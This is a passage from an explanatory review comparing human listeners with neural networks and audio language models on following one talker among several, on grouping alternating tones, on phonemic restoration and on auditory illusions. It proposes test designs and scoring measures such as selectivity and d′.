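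*Unified Target-Speaker ASR with Text and Enrollment Speech Cues* (2026) uses both text and a voice sample as cues. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) uses the wake word, so a voice assistant can follow whoever woke it without a stored recording of that person.

Test recordings can also contain unintended cues. If the target is always louder or always starts first, a model can succeed without comparing voices. The simplest remedy is to use every mixture twice, with each talker as the target once. A model can also match the voice sample to the target by their shared microphone and room if both come from the same recording session. To counter this, Griffith and colleagues filtered either the sample or the target in half of their training examples, so that the two sounded as if they came from different equipment.

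### Scoring the answers

Suppose two models each report one word in 200 trials with two talkers. These are invented results.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's word | 120 | 120 |
| Other talker's word (intrusion) | 70 | 10 |
| Any other word, or none | 10 | 70 |

Both models score 60% correct. Model A evidently recognises words well but often picks the wrong talker, so its developer should work on how it uses the cue. Model B rarely confuses the talkers but misses many words, which suggests energetic masking.

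For whole sentences, the tester compares the answer with both talkers' transcripts and ignores words that occur in both, such as "the". If the answer is a single word from a known moment, it is safer to accept the words next to it too, since a listener may follow the right voice but report a neighbouring word. For this reason, Griffith and colleagues counted any word from the target's clip as correct and any word from the other talker's clip as an intrusion.

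Selectivity needs a second set of questions, about the talker to be ignored:

selectivity = accuracy on the talker to be followed − accuracy on the talker to be ignored.

A model can do well on intrusions and badly on selectivity. Software that transcribes both talkers perfectly and keeps their words separate makes no intrusions, but its selectivity is zero because it can answer questions about either talker equally well.

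### Attention as a set of gains

Griffith and colleagues used a cued task to test an idea from neuroscience. When an animal attends to a feature such as a colour or a pitch, neurons tuned to that feature respond more strongly, as if their activity had been multiplied. Researchers did not know whether such multiplication is enough to explain how people follow a voice.

Each trial began with two seconds of one person talking. After a half-second pause, the same person said something else while other sounds played. The task was to choose, from a list of 800 words, the one the person was saying at the midpoint of this two-second mixture.

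The researchers built a neural network with a simulated cochlea for each ear, followed by several stages that extract increasingly complex features. It does the task in four steps:

1. Pass the cue through the network and average the activity of each feature over time. Call the average m.
2. Turn each average into a gain, g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 + exp(−θ₂(m − θ₃))).
3. Pass the mixture through the same network, multiplying every feature by its gain at each stage.
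4. Choose the most probable of the 800 words.

The network learns θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ separately for each stage. If these were 0.1, 10 and 0.5, for example, a feature that averaged 0.9 during the cue would get a gain of 0.98, and one that averaged 0.1 would get a gain of 0.12. If the cue is a low voice, features that respond to low pitch pass almost unchanged, while those that respond to high pitch are mostly suppressed.

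The researchers trained the network on about four million examples set in simulated rooms, each with one to six distracting sounds. Training rewarded only correct words and used no human answers, so the network was not taught to copy human mistakes. In half the examples, the distracting sounds came from the same place as the target, so the network could not rely on location alone. The researchers trained 13 versions with different architectures and averaged the results of the ten that did best on validation data.

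### How people and the networks compared

In the main experiment, 195 native English speakers did the task online, with the same signal in both ears. The SNR ranged from −9 to +3 dB, and the masker could be one or more talkers, babble, steady noise, music or a recorded scene. The networks came close to the listeners' overall accuracy, and their accuracy varied with SNR and masker in a similar way. Listeners and networks both did better when the competing talker was of the other sex or spoke Mandarin instead of English.

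Intrusions were rare overall, though people made slightly more of them than networks did. In both, intrusions increased at lower SNRs and when the two talkers were of the same sex. Shortening the cue to one second or half a second made little difference to either people or networks.

Another experiment tested 90 listeners on resynthesised speech. Whispered speech was about as easy to recognise as ordinary speech when one person was talking, but much harder when a second person was also whispering. Speech whose frequency components no longer formed a harmonic series was modestly harder to recognise when there was a second talker. The networks showed the same pattern.

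Griffith and colleagues then tested the networks with published experiments on talker location. Spatial release from masking is the SRT with target and masker in the same place minus the SRT with them apart. If moving the masker away lowers the threshold from −2 to −10 dB, the release is 8 dB. A single masker on one side is a poor test of attention, because the head shields the far ear from it and so improves the SNR there. The experiment therefore placed one competing talker on each side of the target, at equal angles of up to 40 degrees, which kept the SNR equal at the two ears. The networks' thresholds fell with separation about as much as those of the 18 people in the original study.

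The networks also benefited when the talkers only seemed to be in different places. When the same sound arrives from two directions a few milliseconds apart, people hear it as coming from the direction it arrived from first, presumably because later arrivals are usually echoes. In the original experiment, the target and a competing talker both came from straight ahead. Adding a second copy of the competing talker 60 degrees to the right, starting 4 milliseconds earlier, made the target easier to understand, even though it added interfering sound. A system that only measured the amount of interference would have done worse with the second copy.

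Running a network costs little, so the researchers tried every combination of target and masker positions and looked for effects that nobody had properly tested in people. Two stood out:

- Moving the competing talkers up or down helped much less than moving them sideways by the same angle.
- A small sideways separation was enough when the target was straight ahead, but a target at 90 degrees to the side needed a much larger one.

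The researchers confirmed the difference between vertical and horizontal separation with 33 listeners in a room with an array of loudspeakers, and the difference between front and side with 28. People started at about the same level as the networks but improved with practice, perhaps because they got used to the room, whereas the networks' weights were fixed. Overall, people did somewhat better. McDermott told MIT News, in *How the brain handles the "cocktail party problem"*, that he sees this kind of screening as an exciting use for such models.

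To find out whether the gains mattered, the researchers trained four other networks on the same examples and compared each with people across 200 experimental conditions.

| Network | How the cue acts | RMSE from people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Gains at every stage, before normalisation | 7.4 |
| Early gains only | Gains on the cochlea's output | 13.4 |
| No gains | Cue enters as extra input channels | 16.4 |
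| Gains after normalisation | Gains at every stage, after normalisation | 17.2 |
| Late gains only | Gains at the last stage | 21.9 |

Normalisation rescales the activity within a stage, so when it follows the gains, strengthening some features weakens the rest. The order of these two steps apparently matters a lot. The network with only late gains got no benefit from spatial separation.

Of these networks, the one without gains is most like an audio language model, which also receives the cue as extra input and has to learn how to use it. It matched people less closely, but this does not mean that audio language models cannot behave like people. Griffith and colleagues think a large enough network of this kind, trained on enough data, could probably match their main design, perhaps by learning something equivalent to the gains.

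### Are some confusions unavoidable?

Griffith and colleagues suggest that many intrusions, in which people report the wrong talker's words, result from similarity between the voices rather than lost concentration. Two voices of the same sex share many features, so any gain that lets the target through also lets through part of the other voice, which would make some intrusions unavoidable. The networks had no lapses of attention, and their training rewarded only correct words, yet they confused talkers in the same conditions as people and nearly as often.

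This argument is convincing for listeners who select a talker by voice, from a short sample, within a two-second clip, but it is weaker as a case for a general limit. The networks set their gains once, from the cue, and could not refine them as the target kept talking. Two-second clips also leave little chance to use meaning, as Cherry's listeners did. A system with longer recordings and more context might avoid many of these errors, so developers shouldn't excuse intrusions just because people make them too.

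The experiment adapts easily to an audio language model:

1. Choose recordings in which each person says at least two different things, and use one as the cue and the other in the mixture.
2. Give the model the cue, a second of silence and the mixture, and state in the prompt that the first voice is the one to follow.
3. Ask for the whole sentence, because a request for the middle word also tests timing.
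4. Vary the SNR, the sex of the competing talker and the language, and use every mixture twice with the roles reversed.
5. Add trials with no competing talker, to find the best score the model can reach, and trials in which the cued person is absent.
6. Play the same files to people through headphones, with the same signal in both ears, and count target words, intrusions and other errors for both.

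Each of the 195 listeners did 184 trials, while the networks processed all 44,896 mixtures. A tester can also give each listener only some of the mixtures the model processes and still compare averages for each condition, but an item-by-item comparison has to use the mixtures that people heard.

### Two stories at once

In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) tested whether existing audio language models can follow a described voice. They recorded people reading short stories of about three minutes in Hindi, Kannada and Indian English. They shortened every pause to at most 150 milliseconds, which left few gaps in one story through which to hear another, and then mixed a man's story with a woman's at 0 dB. Forty people, half of them native speakers of Hindi and half of Kannada, listened to mixtures in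 English and their own language and were told to attend to the man or the woman. Afterwards they answered ten questions about each story, including the one they had tried to ignore, choosing from four possible answers each time.

The models received the same recordings and questions, with a prompt to focus only on the male or the female speaker. The table shows accuracy (%) for the Hindi mixtures.

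| | Story to follow | Story to ignore | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 59.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 | 82.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o audio | 83.5 | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 34.5 | 31.5 | 3.0 |

Each figure is based on 200 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±6 points for Gemini's selectivity and about ±7 for GPT-4o's. Gemini therefore treated the two stories differently, while GPT-4o's difference could be due to chance. Audio Flamingo 3, a small open-weight model, also has a selectivity near zero, but in its case this is because it understood so little of the Hindi mixtures that its scores on both stories were not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Selectivity is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the two accuracies.

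People were much less selective in English, their second language, than in Kannada. In English they scored 72.5% on the story they were meant to follow and 60.4% on the other, compared with 80.8% and 45.0% in Kannada. Kankanala and colleagues conclude that selective attention is easier in one's native language. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored higher than the listeners on the story to follow in English, at 87.8% and 85.8%, though native English speakers would have done better than these listeners.

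### Access and obedience

Kankanala and colleagues describe the models as lacking selectivity, because they took in both stories despite the instruction to focus on one. The scores support a narrower conclusion. The prompt told the model to focus on one speaker and answer the questions, but half the questions were about the other speaker, so the model could not obey both instructions. A model that answered that half correctly must have had access to the other speaker's speech (or guessed well), but it was also doing part of what the prompt asked.

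People also had to answer from memory, while the models had the recording and the questions together. People who could see the questions and replay the recording might also score well on both stories.

The scores on the ignored story are also hard to interpret without knowing how many questions people could answer from the questions' wording alone. With a correction for blind guessing among four options, a score of 59% corresponds to understanding about 45% of the material. That seems high compared with the results for Cherry's listeners, who could report no words from the ignored ear, although they heard the voices in separate ears and had a demanding task. Some of the questions may have been answerable from common sense or from hints in the other nine questions about the same story.

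A control without audio would settle this. The tester gives people and models the questions alone and expresses each score as a share of the possible improvement:

access = (accuracy − accuracy without audio) ÷ (1 − accuracy without audio).

Kankanala and colleagues report no control test without audio. If, hypothetically, both people and GPT-4o scored 45% on such a test, access to the ignored Hindi story would be about 25% for people and 67% for GPT-4o.

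Separating access from obedience takes recordings in which both talkers give a different answer to the same question. Suppose a woman says that the train leaves at nine while a man says that it leaves at ten. The tester uses the recording in three separate sessions:

- *When does the woman say the train leaves?* "Ten" is an intrusion.
- *When does the man say the train leaves?* "Ten" shows access to his speech.
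- *Report only what the woman says, and decline questions about anyone else. When does the man say the train leaves?* "Ten" is disobedience, and declining is obedience only if the model also answers the same question about the woman.

A good meeting assistant would answer "nine" and "ten" and then decline. It would show no selectivity on the first two questions, which would not be a fault. Declining matters when the other person never agreed to be recorded. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) introduced SH-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model attends to the main speaker and refuses questions about bystanders, along with training data intended to improve this.

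### Newer models

The models in the story experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Results from 2026 suggest that following one talker is still a weak point, even though the best models now beat people on broader listening tests. In *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark based on a theory of human cognitive abilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 76.8 and people averaged 63.3, but people beat all 26 models on the auditory processing part. The MSI-Bench experiment with overheard facts isolates competing talkers, which RAIL's averages do not, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell far short of people in it even when the voice to catch was the louder one.

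Following a conversation also requires attributing each remark to the right person. For *M3-SLU*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) wrote nearly 13,000 questions about recordings of dinner parties, meetings and other conversations. Some are about whether the same person made two remarks, which is often impossible to tell from a transcript without names. They found that models often recognised the words but failed to identify who had said them. An intrusion in a two-talker test could arise in the same way, if a model recognises both sentences correctly but attributes them to the wrong voices.

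*MP-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents as participants in group conversations. It tests models on the audio and, as a control, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct transcript without speaker labels. If an audio model scores no higher than Gemini does with the transcript, it either gained nothing from hearing the voices or lost at least as much by mishearing words.

### Recognisers built for one talker

Companies also build recognisers specifically to transcribe a chosen person. Xiaomi (2026) describes one in the *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report*. The recogniser takes a single recording containing one to four seconds of the person's voice, a second of silence and then the mixture. An encoder processes this recording and passes its output to a language model. The table compares the recogniser's word error rate (%) with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the same kind of voice sample, and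 Qwen3-ASR, an ordinary recogniser.

| | Two talkers, artificial mixture | Three talkers, artificial mixture | Real meetings (AMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 92.2 | 160.8 | 38.2 |

Qwen3-ASR had no cue to which talker it should follow in the artificial mixtures, and its WER was 92% with two talkers and 161% with three. If the sentences were equally long, a recogniser that transcribed every talker perfectly would have WERs of 100% and 200%, because every word from the additional talkers would count as an insertion. Qwen3-ASR may therefore have recognised much of the speech, and its scores are weak evidence of how well it copes with overlap.

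Judging by Xiaomi's result, a system with a short voice sample and enough context can avoid most intrusions from a second talker. Xiaomi's error rate was 1.7% on single talkers from the same collection of audiobooks, and a second talker added only about one percentage point. However, the two-talker recordings are easier than two-second clips with complete overlap, because they have whole sentences with random starting times, which leave parts of many sentences uncovered. Breaking down the errors by talker sex would show whether the remaining ones occur where people also make them.

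The error rate rose to 22% in the real meetings, which had distant microphones, echo and spontaneous speech. This figure is more relevant than the 2.9% when choosing a recogniser for meetings.

When the chosen person says nothing, the correct transcript is empty. Xiaomi tested this with recordings that contained only other people. Its recogniser correctly returned nothing for 79.6% of the English recordings, and Gemini did so for 81.8%. Ordinary recognisers never did. When the chosen person was speaking alone, however, Gemini wrongly returned nothing 21.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Xiaomi's recogniser.

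Hearing scientists have a measure for this situation, because a listener who says "I heard nothing" more often will also make fewer false alarms. It is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Counting any transcript as a "yes", Xiaomi's recogniser has a hit rate of 99.6% and a false-alarm rate of 20.4%, which gives a d′ of about 3.5. Gemini has 78.7% and 18.2%, for a d′ of about 1.7. Gemini was therefore much worse at telling whether the person was present, and its high rejection rate mostly reflects a readiness to return nothing. Even so, Xiaomi's recogniser transcribed a stranger in one of every five recordings without the target, which could be a serious problem in an assistant that acts on what it transcribes.

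Some of these systems reason in words before they transcribe. In *Thinking in Cocktail Party*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a recogniser to write down how many people are talking, the sex of each, and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely each voice resembles the sample. It then transcribes the closest voice. Learning these steps reduced the error rate on two-talker mixtures from 7.4% to 5.3%, and reinforcement learning on difficult examples reduced it to 4.8%. With three talkers, the error rate fell from 17.2% to 12.2%.

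Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 can reason in the same way, but reasoning helps it much less. It lowered the model's error rate from 4.11% to 3.87% on the same two-talker test and hardly changed it with three talkers. Xiaomi trained the model on about a million hours of speech, compared with fewer than 6,000 for the earlier system, so it may already have learned to compare voices without writing out the comparison.

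Another approach separates the target's voice before speech recognition. Such programs can return the wrong voice, so that the whole sentence is an intrusion. *Speaker-Consistent Grounding for Confusion-Resilient LLM-Based Target Speech Extraction* (2026) reduces this risk by producing five candidates: one from the whole voice sample, three from separate parts of it, and one from applying the sample differently. A separate speaker-recognition program then picks the candidate closest to the sample. This check cannot help if all five candidates contain the wrong voice.

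### Several conversations in one room

The hardest of these tests comes from the CHiME series of speech-recognition competitions. For the ninth edition, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (*A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, 2025) recorded up to eight friends around a table in up to four simultaneous conversations. A camera in the middle filmed everyone and recorded a single channel of sound. Each competing system is given the position of each person's face in the video and must transcribe that person's words and work out who is talking with whom.

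Recognisers that used only sound had error rates above 100%. The best off-the-shelf system that also read lips had an error rate of 55.4%, which fell to 49.9% after further training on recordings from the task. Most of the remaining errors were insertions, as would be expected if words from neighbouring conversations were leaking into the transcript, but confirming this would require counting the words that came from those conversations.

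The comparison between sound and video depends on which cue identifies the talker as well as on the quality of the information. The cue here is a face, which a system without video cannot use. A recogniser given a few seconds of each person's voice might have an error rate well below 100% on sound alone. Human listeners would also need the right cue, and the benchmark would be easier to interpret if people had tried to transcribe the same single channel.

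Grouping people into conversations turned out to be easier than transcribing them. The baseline ignores the words and relies on the fact that people in one conversation mostly take turns. For each pair it computes

score = 1 − (time both talk at once ÷ time either talks),

and it groups people whose scores are high. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this reached 0.82. Timing could therefore serve as an additional cue for following a talker, since a reply usually begins when the other person stops.

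### What a single channel rules out

A person at that table could use the directions of the voices, but a model with one channel cannot, and many models use only one even when the recording has two. *STAR-Bench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 20 recordings in which the right channel was the left channel with every sample multiplied by −1. People easily recognised the sounds. The models failed because their software averages the two channels, which cancelled every sample to zero and left the models with silence.

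*STAR-Bench* also includes questions about location in real two-channel recordings, such as which of two speakers is further to the right or which way a car is moving. With three possible answers, guessing gives 33.3%. People scored 73.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.6% and GPT-4o audio 41.7%. The human score comes from ten students who answered about a tenth of the questions. The researchers had also kept only questions that most experts could answer, so the comparison somewhat favours people, but the gap is still large.

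Liu and colleagues then gave the models the left and right channels as two separate recordings and explained which was which. GPT-4o improved to 45.4%, but Gemini fell to 40.8%. Receiving both channels is evidently not enough, because a model also has to compare them closely, and few models have had training that would teach them to do this.

Averaging the channels removes most of the basis for spatial release from masking and all of the timing differences between the ears. It keeps pitch, accent and the other qualities of a voice, which were the only cues available to the 195 listeners in Griffith and colleagues' main experiment. If a model confuses a man with a woman at 0 dB, the missing channel therefore does not explain the error. Xiaomi's test on Chinese meetings used only one of the array's eight microphones, and its recogniser still got about four-fifths of the characters right.

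A developer who needs spatial hearing can put a program that combines several microphones in front of the model, or train an encoder that accepts two channels. Playing the model a sentence with one channel inverted is a useful check before measuring spatial release. If the transcript is empty or unrelated to the sentence, any difference between the model's thresholds for separated and co-located talkers comes from how the channels add together rather than from attention to a location.

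## Testing how a model groups sounds

To follow one voice, a listener has to group its sounds into a single stream. This grouping is hard to study with speech because pitch, timing, location and meaning can all help at once. Hearing scientists therefore often use a pattern of two tones, which gives listeners few cues besides frequency and timing.

### The alternating-tone experiment

The pattern, which Siedenburg and colleagues trace to the Dutch researcher van Noorden, repeats a low tone A, a higher tone B, the low tone again and a silence (ABA–). Billig and Carlyon (2015), in *Automaticity and Primacy of Auditory Streaming*, used a typical version:

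1. Play tone A, at around 800 Hz, for 50 milliseconds.
2. After 75 milliseconds of silence, play tone B, which is four or eight semitones higher, for 50 milliseconds.
3. After another 75 milliseconds, play tone A again.
4. Wait 200 milliseconds and start again, so that a new triplet begins every half second. Continue for about 18 seconds.

A semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys and raises the frequency by about 6%. With A at 800 Hz, B is therefore at about 1,008 Hz or 1,270 Hz.

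When A and B are close in frequency, people hear one stream with a galloping rhythm. When the tones are far apart in frequency, people no longer hear the gallop but two separate streams, one with a low tone every 250 milliseconds and the other with a high tone every 500. When the tones are played faster, a smaller frequency gap is enough to split them into two streams.

At intermediate gaps, listeners differ in which way they hear the same sound, and one person's perception can switch back and forth. People usually hear a gallop at first, and the chance that they hear two streams builds up over several seconds or tens of seconds, according to *Stimulus Pauses and Perturbations Differentially Delay or Promote the Segregation*. The build-up is faster with wide gaps and fast tones, and a sudden change in loudness, location or timing can make listeners hear the gallop again. In *Buildup and bistability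 in auditory streaming as an evidence accumulation process*, Nguyen, Rinzel and Curtu (2020) describe spontaneous alternation after the build-up, with each way of hearing the tones lasting a few seconds.

The human result to compare with a model's is therefore the proportion of listeners who hear two streams at a given frequency gap, tempo and time since the sound began, not a single answer. Reports made after 15 seconds are the wrong comparison for a model that received a three-second clip.

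Speech can split in the same way. In *Lexical Influences on Auditory Streaming*, listeners heard one syllable, such as "stone", over and over for 150 seconds. After a few seconds the "s" seemed to separate from the rest, leaving a hiss and the nonsense word "dohne". Similarly, the nonsense syllable "stome" split into a hiss and the real word "dome". Listeners then alternated between hearing the whole syllable and hearing its two parts, much as they do with tones.

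### Asking listeners and testing them

The simplest way to find out how many streams people hear is to ask them. But their answers also depend on where they draw the line between one stream and two, which they may shift to please the experimenter. A language model's answer may not even be based on the sound.

Objective tests use a task that is easier when the tones are grouped in a particular way. Billig and Carlyon occasionally played the B tone 50 milliseconds late, so that the silences before and after it were 125 and 25 milliseconds instead of 75 each. The delay is easy to notice when the tones are heard as a gallop, but once they have split into two streams, it is harder to judge the timing of a tone in one stream against a tone in the other. As expected, the 12 listeners missed more late tones with a frequency gap of eight semitones than with a gap of four, and more near the end of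 a sequence than near the start.

Splitting may not have caused this, because people also judge the silence between just two tones less accurately when the tones differ more in frequency. Billig and Carlyon therefore had the same listeners report whether they heard one stream or two while they listened for late tones. Listeners did better when they heard one stream than when they heard two, even after the analysis allowed for the frequency gap and the position in the sequence. The late-tone task thus at least partly measures grouping in people.

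Another kind of task gets easier when the tones split into separate streams. For example, the listener may have to detect one A tone that differs in loudness from the other A tones, while the loudness of the B tones varies at random. The odd tone is hard to notice when the A and B tones form a single stream, and easier when the A tones form their own. *Using a staircase procedure for the objective measurement of auditory stream integration* (Spielmann, Schröger and colleagues, 2013) measured thresholds for both kinds of task with identical sounds. Using both is especially valuable with a model, because if widening the frequency gap makes the timing task harder and the loudness task easier, a general weakness with tones cannot be the reason.

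### Turning the task into a model test

A tester can give a model two clips that are identical except that the B tone in the last triplet of one is late, and ask which clip has the late tone. Guessing would score 50%. The control uses only the last triplet, which gives the tones no time to split into separate streams. The following invented scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | One triplet, 1 semitone | One triplet, 8 semitones | Long sequence, 1 semitone | Long sequence, 8 semitones |
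|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 95 | 88 | 94 | 65 |
| Model A | 90 | 62 | 89 | 61 |
| Model B | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 |

The cost of splitting is the loss from the longer sequence at the wide gap, minus the same loss at the narrow gap:

cost = (single wide − sequence wide) − (single narrow − sequence narrow).

The cost is (88 − 65) − (95 − 94) = 22 points for the listeners and zero for Model A. Model A has trouble comparing times across frequencies, and it does just as badly on a single triplet as on a long sequence. A tester who used only long sequences would see it drop from 89% to 61% and wrongly conclude that it splits the tones as people do. Model B also has a cost of zero, but only because it cannot do the timing task at all, so its score doesn't show how it groups the tones.

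Many real models may be like Model B. In *SonicBench* (2026), a benchmark of basic physical properties of sound, most of the audio language models tested scored within a few points of 50% when comparing two sounds by duration or tempo. People scored 100% on duration and 97% on tempo. A tester should therefore start with the single triplet and increase the delay until the model gets most trials right.

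At this tempo, a B tone that is more than 75 milliseconds late runs into the next A tone. Slowing the sequence allows longer delays, but it also makes the tones less likely to split into separate streams. Qwen3-Omni's encoder produces one vector every 80 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond delay would have to show up mostly as a difference in the values within each vector.

Tests of build-up also need a different design for models. Billig and Carlyon compared delayed tones near the start and end of the same sequence. This works for people because they hear the early tones before the rest of the sequence. But many encoders process a whole clip at once, so their representation of an early tone can reflect later ones. The tester should therefore compare short clips with long ones.

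Tones may also be an unfair test for systems that learned mostly from speech. In *RAIL*, the median scores of 26 audio language models were between 0.56 and 0.74 on listening tasks where knowledge of language helps, and between 0.31 and 0.42 on purely perceptual ones. A speech version of the test could repeat "stone" and lengthen the silence after the "s" in one repetition. Asking which repetition was odd would be better than asking for a transcript, because some recognisers repeat words in a loop anyway.

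### Networks that learned to group

Researchers have run classic grouping experiments on neural networks built for the purpose. In *A Gestalt inference model for auditory scene segregation*, Chakrabarty and Elhilali (2019) asked whether a network could learn Bregman's grouping cues from recordings of speech, music and nature without source labels. The first of the network's three stages learns patterns lasting about 30 milliseconds, and the second learns patterns of up to 600 milliseconds. The third strengthens the connections between units active at the same time and weakens the others.

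The trained network reproduced several human results without further adjustment. It separated alternating tones when they were far apart in frequency, and the separation built up faster when the frequency gap was wider. When the two tones sounded at the same time, it grouped them together regardless of the gap. It was also more likely to separate a tone from a background of other tones when that tone did not fit their harmonic series or started at a different time.

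Chakrabarty and Elhilali then switched off parts of the network to see which results depended on them:

- Without the units that respond to harmonic patterns, the network still split alternating tones, but it was much worse at separating mistuned tones and at recognising speech in noise.
- Without the units that respond to onsets, it had most trouble with spoken digits such as "three", "six" and "seven", which contain prominent unvoiced consonants.
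- Without adaptation, which suppresses weakly active units, tones nine semitones apart took many seconds to split instead of one or two.
- Without the third stage, it treated simultaneous and alternating tones alike, and the build-up disappeared.

The last result is limited as evidence about learning, because the researchers designed the third stage around a theory that sounds which rise and fall together belong together, and did not train it on recordings. The network learned the harmonic and onset cues from natural sound, but the rule that keeps simultaneous tones together was largely built in.

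*Sound Source Separation Mechanisms of Different Deep Networks* (2022) avoids this problem by testing three networks whose designs were not based on hearing. The researchers trained the networks on 180,000 mixtures of speech, music and everyday sounds to separate pairs of recordings, such as a woman talking and birdsong. They then played the networks alternating A and B tones, which were unlike anything in the training data, and measured how cleanly each network put the A tones in one output and the B tones in the other.

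All three networks separated the tones better when the frequency gap was wider and, in general, when the tempo was faster. One version of ConvTasNet, a convolutional network, closely followed the boundary van Noorden measured in people. The other two designs depended more on frequency than on tempo, and one version of DPTNet separated any tones more than about five semitones apart, regardless of tempo. The networks had extra difficulty separating two simultaneous tones when one had exactly twice the frequency of the other, which suggests that they had also learned something about harmonics.

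The researchers conclude that people and networks arrive at the same best strategy because they face the same task. The results support this much better for frequency than for tempo, which one version ignored. The comparison is also indirect because these networks always produce two outputs and cannot report a single stream. The researchers count poor separation as hearing one stream, but it could also mean that the network handles short tones badly. The sequences also lasted at most about four seconds, which is too short to compare much of the build-up.

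As of December 2026, no alternating-tone test of an audio language model appears to have been published. *SonicBench* covers timing but not grouping, and the benchmark in *From Sounds to Scenes* tests what a model concludes from a scene, not which sounds it assigns to which source. It is therefore unknown whether current audio language models split tones at the same frequency gaps as people, or whether they show any build-up.

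### Hearing through a gap

Listeners also have to decide whether a sound continues when a louder one covers it. If a short burst of loud noise replaces part of a steady tone, people tend to hear the tone continue behind the noise, an effect called the continuity illusion. If that part is silent instead, they hear the tone stop and start again.

The equivalent in speech is phonemic restoration. *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* describes the original experiment, in which Richard Warren cut the first "s" out of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence and put a cough in its place. Listeners said no speech sound was missing, and they could not tell exactly where the cough had been. They located a silent gap accurately, according to *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer’s disease and semantic dementia*.

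People restore a missing sound only if the added sound could have hidden it. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* explains that the added sound must be at least as loud as the missing one and cover the same frequencies at the same time. Expectation then helps determine what people hear. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* gives the example of noise followed by "ask", which people can hear as "mask" or "task" depending on the context.

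The brain fills in the missing sound as a person listens, rather than only guessing it afterwards. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* reports that, in recordings made directly from people's brains, the auditory cortex responded as if the missing speech sound were there. Before that response, activity in a language area of the left frontal cortex predicted which word the person would later report.

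Filling gaps with noise can even make speech easier to understand. *Phonemic restoration of interrupted locally time-reversed speech* describes an experiment in which noise in gaps of a third of a second raised the intelligibility of sentences by 15%. Another experiment found no improvement for lists of unrelated words, so the noise seems to help people use context. In *Comparing human and automatic speech recognition in a perceptual restoration experiment*, Remes, López and Juvela (2015) note that this benefit inspired a family of recognisers designed to work from incomplete input.

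Modern recognisers seem to respond in the opposite way. In *Under the Hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025) took 30 words such as "taxonomy" and 30 invented ones such as "nastonomy". In each, they added noise to one consonant, replaced it with noise or replaced it with silence. They then used small classifiers to predict, from the encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3, how and where in the mouth a speaker would have made the consonant. For both recognisers, the classifiers did worse when the consonant was replaced with noise than when it was replaced with silence.

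When the classifiers misidentified the sound in a noise-filled gap, they usually chose a fricative, a hissing consonant like "s" or "f". Fricatives accounted for 74% of the errors for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% for Whisper. The encoders apparently represented the noise as part of the word, whereas people hear it as a separate sound covering the word.

The experiment tests only the encoder, so Whisper might still transcribe "taxonomy" correctly. Real words had an advantage over invented ones in wav2vec 2.0 but not in Whisper, perhaps because Whisper's knowledge of words is mostly in the part that generates text. A tester can check the final output by having a recogniser transcribe the same sentences with silent gaps and with noise-filled gaps. People do better when the gaps are filled with noise, so a recogniser that does worse is probably treating the noise as speech.

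### The Auditory Illusion Benchmark

*Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (Kim, Hong and Lee, September 2026) was the first broad comparison of illusions in people and audio language models. It uses 14,829 sounds to cover ten illusions, including the continuity illusion and phonemic restoration. Of these sounds, 10,385 produce an illusion, and the other 4,444 are controls, which are similar but should not produce one.

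Three of the illusions depend mainly on acoustics and how the ear works. One is the missing fundamental, in which tones at 400, 600 and 800 Hz together have the pitch of a 200 Hz tone that isn't there. The other seven also depend on knowledge or expectation. In one of these, a spoken phrase starts to sound like singing when it is repeated. The researchers left out illusions that need two ears.

Twenty people with absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference, answered the same kind of multiple-choice questions as the models. The researchers chose them because some of the illusions require accurate judgments of notes. But such people are rare and may not hear every illusion as others do.

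Each model gets three scores:

- Human-likeness is the share of its answers that match the listeners' majority answer.
- Reality alignment is the share that match what is physically in the sound.
- Susceptibility is human-likeness minus reality alignment.

People have a susceptibility of 1.0 by definition, because the benchmark includes only sounds that produced the intended illusion in the listeners. Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest average among the models, 0.455, giving the human answer 59.5% of the time and the physically correct one 14.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.200. It mostly gave the physically correct answer on the three acoustic illusions (−0.478) but leaned towards the human answer on the other seven (0.385), which Kim and colleagues attribute to expectations learned from language.

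But a program that ignored the sound and always gave the same answer for each illusion would have a susceptibility of 0.799, far higher than any of the models' scores. Susceptibility therefore means little without the controls. The table compares the two for the acoustic illusions, where every question has two possible answers. The last column is the difference in percentage points.

| | Illusory answers to illusions (%) | Wrong answers to controls (%) | Difference |
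|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Same answer every time | 100 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| MuLLaMa | 65.9 | 63.2 | 2.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 58.4 | 59.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.1 | 26.3 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.8 | 27.3 | −4.5 |

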